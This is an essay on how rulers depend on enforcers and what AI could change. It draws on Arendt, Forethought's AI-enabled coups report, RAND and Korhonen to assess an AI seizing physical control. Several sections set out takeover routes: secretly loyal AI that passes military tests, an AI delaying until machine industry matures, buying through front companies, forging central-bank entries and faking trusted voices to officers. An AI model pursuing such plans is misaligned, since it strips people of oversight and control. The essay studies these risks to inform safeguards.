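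Summy's account of a 1953 strike at the Soviet labour camps of Vorkuta shows what happens when guards stop reliably obeying the authorities. Some of the Russian guards sympathised with the prisoners, slipped them supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. The authorities replaced these guards with soldiers who didn't speak Russian, and the strike eventually collapsed, although the prisoners won some of their demands. An AI guard could be a more extreme replacement, because it might understand a leaflet in any language and still not change what it did.

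Galtung and Summy's point limits Sharp's theory more than it refutes it, since Sharp himself said that the effect of refusal depends on what the ruler needs. But it undermines the hope that refusal can bring down any ruler if enough people join in. A ruler loses nothing when people he doesn't rely on refuse to help him, however many they are. The chain has to end with someone he can't do without, and for every ruler so far, the possible candidates have included soldiers and police.

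### Arendt's robot soldiers

The philosopher Hannah Arendt saw that technology could remove this link. In *On Violence* (1969), she uses "power" for what people can do by acting together, and "violence" for coercion with implements such as weapons. Power in this sense lasts only as long as the group does. Her "violence" is close to physical control, while her "power" comes from the kind of support that collective acceptance provides. She describes the extreme form of power as all against one, and the extreme form of violence as one against all, which is impossible without implements.

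Arendt argues that a government always has far better weapons than its subjects, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are prepared to use them. When they stop obeying, the weapons change hands, as happened within hours in parts of the Hungarian revolution of 1956. She concludes that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their owners, who kept control by supporting one another rather than by each having better weapons.

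Arendt thinks only robot soldiers could change the dominance of power over violence. They would remove the human factor completely, she writes, and could conceivably let one man with a push button "destroy whomever he pleased". Her source was a 1968 essay by the engineer M. W. Thring, who expected robots to make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". Thring was wrong by decades at least, but Arendt's point doesn't depend on when such robots arrive.

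Arendt's exception is only that robots could let one person destroy others at will. She does not say that they could let him govern, and she holds that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it". A man with enough robots could empty a city or force its people to dig, but he could not make them regard him as their president.

She also thinks rule by terror damages itself. Terror works by isolating people, and it eventually turns on the ruler's own supporters. She suggests that Stalin's successors relaxed it because they saw that continuing would paralyse the country. But paralysis hurts only a ruler who needs the country to function. If machines grew his food and ran his factories, he would have much less reason to stop.

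*The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) responds to Arendt's worry about robots by arguing that no tyrant is fully autonomous, because people still have to build, program and maintain drones. This is correct, but these people are in a weaker position than soldiers. A soldier can see the crowd in front of him and decide not to fire, whereas an engineer who wrote the targeting software three years earlier would have had to refuse before anyone knew of a crowd. Maintenance workers can still refuse on the day, but a drone with a full battery can fly at least once without them.

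### How many human enforcers a ruler needs

An invented example shows how machines reduce a ruler's dependence on people before they replace everyone. Suppose that an order succeeds only if a share k of all enforcement posts carry it out, and that machines which always obey fill a share m of the posts. People fill the remaining 1 − m. If m is less than k, people must supply the missing k − m, so the share of human enforcers who have to obey is

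(k − m) / (1 − m)

Once m reaches k, the ruler needs none of them. The numbers below are for a force with 1,000 posts and k = 0.6.

| Machines that always obey | Human enforcers | Humans who must obey | Share of the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| 100 | 900 | 500 | 56% |
| 300 | 700 | 300 | 43% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 0% |

The first 100 machines lower the required share by about 4 percentage points, while the last 100 lower it by 20. A country could therefore automate a third of its police and army, see that most human officers could still block an unlawful order, and wrongly conclude that automating the next third would be just as safe.

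The ruler can also choose which 20% of his human enforcers to rely on. With 500 machines, he needs 100 obedient people, and he may be able to fill those posts with relatives, clients and members of his own party. La Boétie's tyrant needed a chain reaching down to thousands or millions of people, but this ruler could rule with a small part of it.

By the same arithmetic, machines can also hinder a ruler. If a share r of the posts belongs to machines that always refuse unlawful orders, he needs k / (1 − r) of the human enforcers to carry one out. With 300 such machines, he needs 600 of the 700 people, or 86%. With 400, he needs every human enforcer, and with more than 400 he can't succeed. The outcome therefore depends on whom the machines obey, and in which cases, rather than on their number.

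The formula leaves out who commands the machines. A president may have the legal authority to order them to act, but somebody else may hold the codes or control the software updates. If three officers have to enter a code together, any one of them can block the order by refusing, however many machines there are. The president then depends on three people he can't easily replace, instead of 600 he could.

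The formula also leaves out the people who maintain the machines and the suppliers that a force depends on if it needs parts every week.

Finally, someone might turn the machines against the ruler. An obedient human force is harder to build, but it is also harder to take over, because soldiers usually change sides a few at a time. An intruder who gains control of the software shared by 600 machines can turn them all at once. The ruler, who had needed no human enforcers, would then be unable to carry out any order, since only 400 of the 1,000 posts would be left.

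k also varies. Holding a palace and a television station for a day might take a small fraction of a country's forces, while collecting taxes in every village could take most of them. Human enforcers who refuse might fight the machines instead of going home, which would raise k. But if enforcers expect the machines to win, many who would otherwise have refused may obey.

### A coup with few people in it

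In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, published *AI-enabled coups*. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. A traditional coup needs many participants, any of whom can refuse to take part or warn the government. The report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

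In one of these, a head of state or military commander replaces human personnel with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. This is the case in which m reaches k. In another, the people who build an AI system could secretly train it to serve them while it passes the army's tests, and it would reveal its loyalty only after the army had come to rely on it. In the third, a few people at an AI company or in government could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers until they were strong enough to take over.

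The argument's main weakness is that it relies on AI systems that don't exist yet, especially machines able to replace most soldiers. But the table shows that complete replacement isn't necessary. Coup plotters also usually need only to hold a few important places and convince the other units that resistance is pointless, rather than fight a whole army.

Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to make refusal possible again. Developers would set rules against using AI to seize power and check their systems for hidden loyalties, and governments would buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. To see how using several suppliers helps, suppose that a plotter needs 600 of the 1,000 enforcers, and that 600 of the 1,000 are machines. If one supplier built all the machines and the plotter secretly controls its software, he needs no human enforcers. If three suppliers built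 200 machines each, and he controls only one supplier's machines while the other 400 refuse him, he also needs all 400 human enforcers. The measure fails if all three suppliers built on the same AI model and the hidden loyalty is in that model.

Later in 2025, *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI agents in government should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional or criminal law. The machines in the formula would then count against a lawless ruler instead of for him. But rulers who seize power often claim to be acting legally, by declaring an emergency or obtaining a ruling from a friendly court, and the machines would have to decide whether to accept that claim. Soldiers have always faced the same problem, but they don't all reach the same decision at the same moment, as the machines might.

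### When the AI acts for itself

Contributors to the forum LessWrong discussed the Forethought report and whether a coup by people using AI would make a takeover by AI more or less likely. One argued that the two dangers go together, because plotters have to trust their AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to keep those systems under control at the same time. If the systems have goals of their own, the coup gives them an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves. The contributor also noted that if the systems handed power over to the plotters as instructed, this would be evidence that their developers had succeeded in making them obedient.

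A would-be dictator replaces his human guards with machines because humans can refuse. But those guards are also the people who could have switched the machines off. If the machines can refuse too, he is in the same position as Hume's sultan and has to take his guards' opinions into account. He may also understand these guards less well than the sultan understood the mamluks, and they may all share one opinion.

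The classical argument applies differently to a person using obedient machines than to an AI acting for itself. A machine is obedient, in the sense the formula requires, if it does what its commander wants and has no aim that could lead it to do otherwise. The person then has the goals and makes the decisions. An AI acting for itself has its own goals, and no one gives it orders.

| Claim | A person with obedient machines | An AI acting for itself |
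|---|---|---|
| One body can force only a few people | True of the person, but the machines do the rest | Doesn't apply if the AI can run many machines at once |
| Enforcers can refuse | False of the machines, true of any human enforcers who are left | True of people who work for the AI, and of other AI systems with different goals |
| A ruler needs the people under him | True as far as machines can't provide what he wants | True as far as the AI needs people for electricity, chips and repairs |
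| Force can't by itself create a status | True | True |

La Boétie's remark about two eyes and two hands describes a limit that every human ruler has had. An AI system can run as thousands of copies, each watching a different camera or steering a different vehicle. The AI doesn't have to win anyone over if the copies share the same goals, but they may not. A model trained to follow its user's instructions might treat a message from another copy as it would a message from a stranger. Whether copies would cooperate against people depends on how developers train them.

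A person who attempts a coup often has the advantage of already holding an office. People accept the orders of the president or general in Forethought's first scenario as valid until they realise what he is doing, so he can sign orders to have the machines delivered, the codes changed and doubtful officers transferred. An AI holds no such office, so it would have to do these things through a front, by deception, or by breaking into the systems that carry out the orders.

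An AI may also need less from people than a human ruler does. Dictators want palaces, admiration, tax revenue and heirs, all of which require other people's cooperation. Some AI systems might want nothing from people except that they not interfere. Such an AI would come closer than any human tyrant to Summy's ruler who needs nothing from his subjects. Strikes and boycotts would then give people no leverage unless they affected something the AI needed to keep running.

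For now, AI depends heavily on human work to keep running, so the people whose refusal would most affect an AI are more likely to be electricians and chip engineers than soldiers. In one respect, it is harder for them to refuse, because an electrician repairing a substation may have no idea who or what is using the power, while a soldier usually knows whose orders he is carrying out.

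## What physical control would require

Electricians and chip engineers can withhold help that an AI needs only as long as machines can't do their work. How much of that work an AI would need machines to do depends on its aims. An AI that only wanted people to leave it alone would need much less physical control than one that wanted to do without them.

### Whether an AI's gain is people's loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks whether people would have to lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it.

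Bales's answer depends on the kind of power. He calls the capacity to do many different things "power-to", and the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't "power-over". The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to. Money, energy and computers help with nearly any goal, so a system with nearly any goal has a reason to acquire them. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich, and the patients can also do more than before. Power-over is always held over someone, though that person isn't necessarily worse off. Basketball players, for example, may want their coach to run their training. So without some further premise, it doesn't follow that humans lose power when AI systems gain it.

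Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people. Under domination, AI systems would have illegitimate power over them. Under incapacitation, people couldn't get food and shelter or build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity would have no say in how civilisation develops. One can happen without the others. For example, people might keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, which would disenfranchise people without incapacitating them.

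An AI might want power over people either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Both reasons apply only to systems in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A less capable system is too weak to control people, and a more capable one doesn't need their work and isn't threatened by their resistance. He leaves open whether any system would ever fall in this zone. Even there, trade might serve an AI better than force, because people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

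But an AI could also incapacitate people without having power over them, by taking the resources they live on. Bales thinks this would be likely only if its goals were very broad. A trading system built to make as much money as possible, forever, has a use for every resource there is, while one built to advise on a single trade in the next minute does not. He considers the arguments for expecting such broad goals speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

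Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will get the power they seek. His examples of power include money, land and factories. An AI could use these because people accept that someone owns them, or because it has physical control of them, which is much harder to get because the AI must be able to keep them regardless of what people accept.

### Three degrees of control

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, lists four things an AI would need in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people afterwards. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively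 show AI to be an extinction threat. They came to think that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible, and that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

An AI that wanted control rather than human extinction could manage with less physical capability, and how much less depends on the degree of control. It could disrupt systems that people run, for instance by stopping a water supply. It could hold particular places and machines and keep people away from them. Or it could run an economy without human help, from mining raw materials to making chips.

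| | Disrupting | Holding | Running an economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A way into other people's control systems | Lasting command of particular machines | Enough robots to do most physical work, and factories to build more |
| Energy | Power for its own computers during the disruption | A local supply and its fuel | Power stations, grids and fuel production |
| Chips | The ones it already runs on | Some spares | Chip plants and everything that supplies them |
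| Repair | Almost none | Technicians or robots, and parts | Machines that can repair one another |
| Transport | None | Deliveries | Ports, roads, vehicles and mines |

Disruption can incapacitate people, but it gives an AI power over them only if the AI can make a credible threat. An AI that controls a place has power over anyone who needs what is there. An AI that ran an economy would no longer need anybody's work, which would take it out of Bales's Goldilocks zone.

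### Disruption

RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. In one, "Robot Insurgency", an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants thought success depended mostly on preparations made before the crisis. Above all, they wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Preparing early makes sense because a waterworks that has scrapped its hand-operated valves can't quickly install new ones during a crisis.

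AI systems may not be able to do even this much on a scale that would threaten human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. That finding is from early in the year, though, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

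An AI's ability to disrupt infrastructure is limited because it depends on the same infrastructure as everyone else. A data centre typically has enough diesel to run for a few days without grid power, after which it needs deliveries. To gain anything by threatening to black out a city, an AI would have to keep its own computers running and convince people that power would return if they gave in. This limit doesn't protect people from an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or that has copies on another grid.

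### Holding places and machines

An AI would need machines on site to hold a building or a power station, and many such machines already exist. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025, after more than 600,000 new installations that year. About 2 million are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

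Most of these robots would be of little use for keeping physical control of anything. A typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to a factory floor that repeats a few movements inside a fence. Humanoid robots could do more, but market researchers estimate that between 10,000 and 20,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025.

The number of robots could matter more as they become more general-purpose. In April 2025 RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also thought that makers and owners could reduce the danger by properly applying existing good security practices. So the number of robots an AI could use depends less on how many exist than on who can change their software.

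The software is improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest robot model as the company's most capable. The model turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, while a second model kept track of the overall job. Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The company did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts the robots made, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

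According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the robots' success rates on other tasks were 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was strikingly good. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a larger test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code, then faced ten new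 scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had delivered. But across all the models and 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The pace of improvement in robots is harder to judge than their current ability. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that relative robot capability had risen more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4 times in the previous year. The measure is the best system's odds of beating an older model called π0, which exaggerates the improvement. The odds rose from roughly 11:1 to 104:1, but the best system's win rate rose only from about 92% to about 99%. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the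 time is more informative. It rose from 25% to 43% on the five benchmarks the company has tracked longest, which is still a large change for three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

An AI holding a power station would need its robots to make repairs, which take many steps. If a robot gets each step right 96% of the time and a repair has 20 steps, it completes only about 44% of repairs without a mistake. If it notices each mistake and can retry the step once, with the same chance of success, it completes about 97% of repairs. Recovering from errors may therefore matter more than making fewer of them, though recovery is impossible when a mistake destroys the only spare part.

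The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that RAND set the bar far too high by asking how an AI could kill everyone, since taking control can require far fewer deaths. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

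The Observatory is right that conquest seldom requires killing most of the conquered. But the bombing of Rotterdam forced the surrender of an army that was already losing to German soldiers, who then occupied the country for five years. Dutch civil servants, railway workers and police kept most of the country running under them. An AI that forced a surrender would also need obedient machines or people willing to work for it to occupy the country.

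### Running an economy without people

Korhonen (2026) asks in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* whether an AI that attacked humanity would also destroy itself. Computers depend on perhaps the most complicated supply chains ever built, and an attack that wrecked those chains would eventually stop the computers.

His toy model follows human industry, machine industry (M) and working computers (C), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Human industry recovers from damage at one rate while the AI disrupts it at another. Machine industry changes according to

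dM/dt = r × C × S × (1 − M) − δ × M

Here r is the rate at which the AI can build, S is the industrial support available from people or machines, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Computers need S to keep working. Once M passes a threshold, machines can supply most of S, and the AI no longer needs human industry.

Suppose the AI leaves human industry alone while it builds, so C and S are both 1. Machine industry then stops growing when new construction only replaces what wears out, which happens at M = r / (r + δ). With invented values of 0.2 for r and 0.05 for δ, it levels off at 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6, the AI could break with people and survive. If r is only 0.05, machine industry levels off at 0.5, and the AI can't safely break with people however long it waits. If it attacks anyway, both industries collapse and its computers fail too.

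Korhonen stresses that the model is illustrative and gives no probabilities, and nobody knows realistic values for r or the threshold. But the model shows how an AI would benefit from waiting. It includes a setting for "strategic delay", under which the AI holds back until machine industry is mature. Until then, an AI that plans to become independent has a strong reason to keep human industry healthy.

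There seems to be no published study of how long a power grid or chip plant would run unattended, but some facts about their parts give a rough idea. Solar panels can produce power for years with little attention, and a nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 months or more between refuellings. But a gas-fired station stops when its pipeline stops delivering gas, and crews have to repair the lines that storms bring down. Chip plants are more fragile. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, and the company took more than a month to return to normal production, even with its staff and suppliers available.

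Building enough robots would also be a problem. Suppose an economy without people needs 100 million general-purpose robots, a small number compared with the human workforce of more than 3 billion. At the 2025 rate of 600,000 industrial robots a year, building them would take about 167 years. If output doubled every year, factories would reach the total in the eighth year, and if it quadrupled every year, in the fifth. The growth rate matters far more than today's stock. Car makers already build about 90 million vehicles a year and could convert some of their plants, so fast growth is conceivable. But robots wear out, and each one needs motors, batteries and chips from other factories, which would have to grow as well.

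### Whether better planning would overcome these limits

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most concerned about takeover, imagine systems far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Such an AI would foresee Korhonen's collapse and avoid it. It might also invent technology that replaced much of today's supply chain, as solar panels can replace a coal mine. The Observatory adds that an AI could hire people for whatever machines couldn't do, and it objects to RAND's method of having people predict what a much more intelligent system would try.

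In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adapt slowly and much important knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. On this view, intelligence doesn't translate directly into power. Korhonen and Vermeer don't say how long the physical limits will last, but both treat continuing to operate without people as a separate requirement that an AI could fail to meet however well it planned.

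The case for planning is strongest where people cause the delay. Suppose a chip plant takes three years, half of it for design, permits, waiting for suppliers and correcting mistakes. Perfect planning might remove that half, but pouring concrete and installing machines would still take 18 months until better construction machines arrived, and a factory would have to make those too. Bostrom's scenario still faces this limit, because the secret preparation has to include building the industry, which would be hard to hide at that size unless it looked like ordinary business.

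The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about an AI breaking with people tomorrow. Both imply that even a brilliant planner would wait, and they mainly disagree about how long. The wait could be a few years if robots soon build robots, or decades if every factory still needs people for the tenth of the work that is hardest to automate. Robot results from late 2026 make a wait of decades less likely than it looked a year earlier, but those results come from short tasks, often in simulation.

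Some future observations would be better evidence about these limits than another benchmark score. The limits would look weak if a working factory or power station ran for a year with robots doing all its repairs, if AI planning cut the time from design to finished chip plant by more than half, or if robot output kept doubling every year. They would look strong if test scores rose while the hours of human maintenance per machine hardly changed. Playground predicts that, if progress since September continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one of the main tests of real robots by November 2027, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task.

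### Requirements that depend on acceptance

Until an AI can run an economy, it has to get most of what it needs from people, who mostly supply it under contract. A utility connects a data centre because a company has signed a contract and pays the bills. A chip maker fills orders from customers who have accounts and, for exports to some countries, a licence. Technicians come because someone employs them or has a service contract, and carriers bring the parts because the paperwork names a consignee. An AI can't be the customer in these dealings, so it needs a person or company that can.

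Access to robots also depends on institutions. Google DeepMind has offered the new robot model to its robotics partners, not to the public. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that many of the robots that could run such software come from China, and that the American government has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. Under the ban, an AI that planned to buy them in the United States would have to find another supplier or have them smuggled in, even though the robots would work as well as before.

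Suppliers only need to accept the account holder and don't need to know that an AI is behind the account. An AI buying through companies could therefore prepare for years without anyone having a chance to refuse. But if suppliers, banks and courts found out, they could cut it off without sending anyone to fight it. The utility could disconnect the site, the bank could freeze the account and the chip maker could cancel the order.

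An AI that seized a data centre would still need supplies from outside. Suppose it holds the site with machines that nobody can get past. It has the building, the chips and the diesel in the tank, but not the company's standing order with the fuel supplier, warranty on the generators or place in the queue for new chips, because those are claims on other people. If the tank holds enough for three days, the AI has three days to persuade or trick somebody into delivering more, or to seize a fuel depot, which will also run out.

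## Turning seized control into accepted authority, and taking acceptance away

An AI that went on to seize the fuel depot would have more diesel, but the refinery that supplies the depot would still owe the AI nothing. Force can take anything that works the same way for whoever has it, such as a tank of fuel, a building or a server, but it can't take money's purchasing power, good title or the validity of a law, because these consist in how other people respond. In February 1981, about 200 armed Civil Guards stormed the Spanish parliament and held some 350 deputies hostage overnight. Any bill they forced through would still have become law only if judges and ministries had agreed to apply it.

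### An altered ledger

Of these, money might be the most tempting to an AI, since the AI could reach the records over a network. A central bank keeps accounts for commercial banks, which settle debts with each other by moving balances between those accounts. Suppose an AI breaks in, adds $10 billion to one bank's balance, and sends that bank convincing orders to pay the money to the AI's front companies. The bank's software registers the higher balance and credits the companies.

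For the first hour, the false entries work like any others. The AI can buy anything that sellers will release as soon as the payment clears. It might spend $50 million on bitcoin, $30 million on a month of computing from a cloud provider, and $120 million on chips for delivery in the spring. It would struggle to spend the rest in time, because larger purchases lead bank staff to call one another and a power station takes months to buy.

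At ten the central bank's staff notice that the balances add up to more than the bank has issued. They reverse the entry and warn the other banks, which freeze the companies' accounts. The chip maker cancels the order and the cloud provider stops the service. The AI keeps the bitcoin if it has the only key, and it has used about $42,000 worth of computing. It ends up with roughly half of one percent of the $10 billion. The banks and sellers will argue in court about who bears the loss.

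A real theft went much the same way in February 2016, when hackers who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers sent 35 payment orders, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. The New York bank carried out five of them, for $101 million. About $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a misspelt name, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. The thieves profited only from the money they moved out of reach before anyone objected.

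An AI that locked the central bank's staff out of the ledger would do more damage but wouldn't gain more purchasing power. The commercial banks have their own records of the previous night's balances and could agree to settle from those. Users of the cryptocurrency Ethereum did something similar in 2016 without a central bank. A thief had exploited faulty code to take coins worth more than $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO, and most users switched to a new version of the ledger that undid the theft. A minority kept using the old version, where the thief still controlled the coins, but coins on that ledger were worth only a fraction as much.

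The AI would be rich only if the banks kept honouring the false entries, perhaps because they couldn't tell them from the true ones. The $10 billion would then be money because the banks accepted it, regardless of how it got into the ledger.

### Coups as contests over expectations

Soldiers who seize a palace also need others to go along with it. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed and others fail, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of the attempts failed.

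Singh treats coups as coordination games, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. This makes them much like the obedience game with its threshold of 3/4. Existing theories treated coups either as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive. This helps explain why coups usually kill few people and why plotters head for the radio station. On Singh's theory, plotters should use the broadcast to claim that they have already won, and spend little time on why they deserve to. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book,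 reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases are from Ghana. Singh sorts them by the plotters' rank, with two coups from the top of the army, two from the middle and three from the bottom. One of the three from the bottom began on 4 June 1979, when a corporal freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings from detention and took him to the broadcasting station in Accra, where Rawlings called on the junior ranks to mutiny. Later that day, Africa Confidential reported, the head of the army shot his way into the same station and announced that the coup had failed. He then changed his message and appealed to Rawlings to come for talks. Soldiers who were still deciding whom to support can't have taken this as a sign that he had won. The army chief died in the fighting, and the mutineers took power.

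Rawlings soon handed over to an elected government, then overthrew it on 31 December 1981. A 1982 newspaper account in the New Zealand archive Papers Past describes how eight dismissed soldiers seized three armoured cars and drove around the main barracks calling for support. They got little response for several hours, until word spread that Rawlings was behind them. The soldiers then joined in and seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed without a struggle. They joined because each now knew of a leader whom the others were likely to follow, even though the plotters had had the same armoured cars all night.

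The eighth case is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed although its leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them, called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost control.

Orbach thinks that Singh underrates ideology. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that the troops would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Once people learned that he had survived the bomb, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that the whole army had joined the coup. Orbach also cites Turkey in 2016, where plotters captured a major television station but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton adds that Singh's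 statistical case relies on only two correlations, those of coup success with the plotters' rank and with the results of earlier coups, and that senior officers may succeed because they command more force.

Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, discusses a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh says nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages. The attempt ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz suspects that whether plotters can get a convincing message out often depends on the regime's legitimacy.

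The theory survives most of this if beliefs about who has a right to rule help shape officers' expectations, as they clearly did in Germany. But then one of Singh's conclusions, that ideology doesn't matter, must be wrong.

### From control to government

A successful coup gives its leaders working control for a few weeks. To govern for longer, they usually try to give people reasons to treat the new arrangement as normal. In Ghana, Rawlings's military government set up defence committees in neighbourhoods and workplaces and presented them as participatory democracy. *Democracy in postcolonial Ghana* (Emiljanowicz and Ibhawoh, 2021) argues that the government used this language to manufacture legitimacy, but that the committees also gave people a limited way to make claims against the state. Rawlings later won two multiparty elections, and he led the country for about 20 years in all (Emiljanowicz,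 2021, *How Jerry Rawlings used democratic structures to legitimize military rule*).

Courts can speed up the acceptance of seized power. In October 1958, weeks after Pakistan's president abolished the constitution and declared martial law, the country's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Dosso* that a successful revolution creates a valid legal order. In 1972, the court overruled that decision in *Asma Jilani* and called General Yahya Khan, who had already lost power, a usurper. Judges seem to find it easier to condemn a usurper who can no longer punish them, so a favourable ruling under military rule is weak evidence that the judges think the ruler has a right to govern.

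In deciding whom to deal with, other governments have traditionally given great weight to effective control, meaning that a government runs most of the country and seems likely to last. The classic case concerns Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two and a half years. His successors annulled his government's contracts, and Britain, which had never recognised his government, objected on behalf of British companies. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held in 1923 that Tinoco's government had been able to bind Costa Rica because it had actually governed the country, however it had come to power. The companies still lost, for other reasons. Since 1980 Britain has normally avoided formally recognising new governments and has instead decided what dealings to have with them.

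Control of a country does not guarantee foreign recognition or access to the state's money abroad. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 and soon ran all of Afghanistan, but the United States froze about $7 billion that the Afghan central bank held in New York. No country formally recognised the Taliban government until Russia did in July 2025.

Possession can also become title over time. In England, the owner of unregistered land generally loses it to a squatter after 12 years. La Boétie describes a slower, informal version of this in his account of subjects who had never known another ruler.

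In the squatter's case, in Tinoco's, and under the Homestead Act, physical control led to a status only because people already accepted a rule that gave it that effect.

### Which steps an AI could repeat

An AI could imitate the broadcast more easily than anything else. It could call every officer in a country at once, in the voice of someone each officer trusts, and report that the others had already changed sides. But each officer also has to believe that her colleagues heard and believed the same report. Secret calls don't show her that, and an open message to all of them gives the real commander a chance to deny it. Officers who know that machines can fake voices may also wait for someone to appear in person.

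Rank and reputation are harder for an AI to draw on. It has no rank, so it would do best working through a general who acted as its public face. It also has no reputation that would lead soldiers to follow it, as they followed Rawlings, though it could impersonate such a figure for as long as the real one stayed silent.

If an AI met the physical requirements for holding a country, it might satisfy the usual test of effective control. Foreign governments would have practical reasons to deal with it, such as citizens trapped there and debts to collect, but they have so far recognised only governments made up of people and might well insist on a human representative. If the AI could keep its machines running, it could also wait longer than any dictator for people to get used to its rule, since it doesn't age and needs no heir.

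When Tinoco, Rawlings and Yahya Khan took power, everyone already accepted that a man could be president and disagreed only about which man. An AI could not gain this advantage just by waiting. To rule openly, it would also need people to accept that a machine could hold the office.

### Obedience out of fear

If an AI controlled armed machines, many people would obey it out of fear. Fear can produce acceptance in Searle's sense, because that acceptance can be grudging. In *Making the Social World*, he counts people as recognizing an institution even if they only acknowledge that they are helpless to reject it.

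Seized control doesn't always become accepted authority. A farmer who stops at an occupying army's checkpoint only obeys, whereas neighbours who rely on the army's land office accept its power. Frightened residents who relied on a land registry that an AI had taken over would also be accepting its power.

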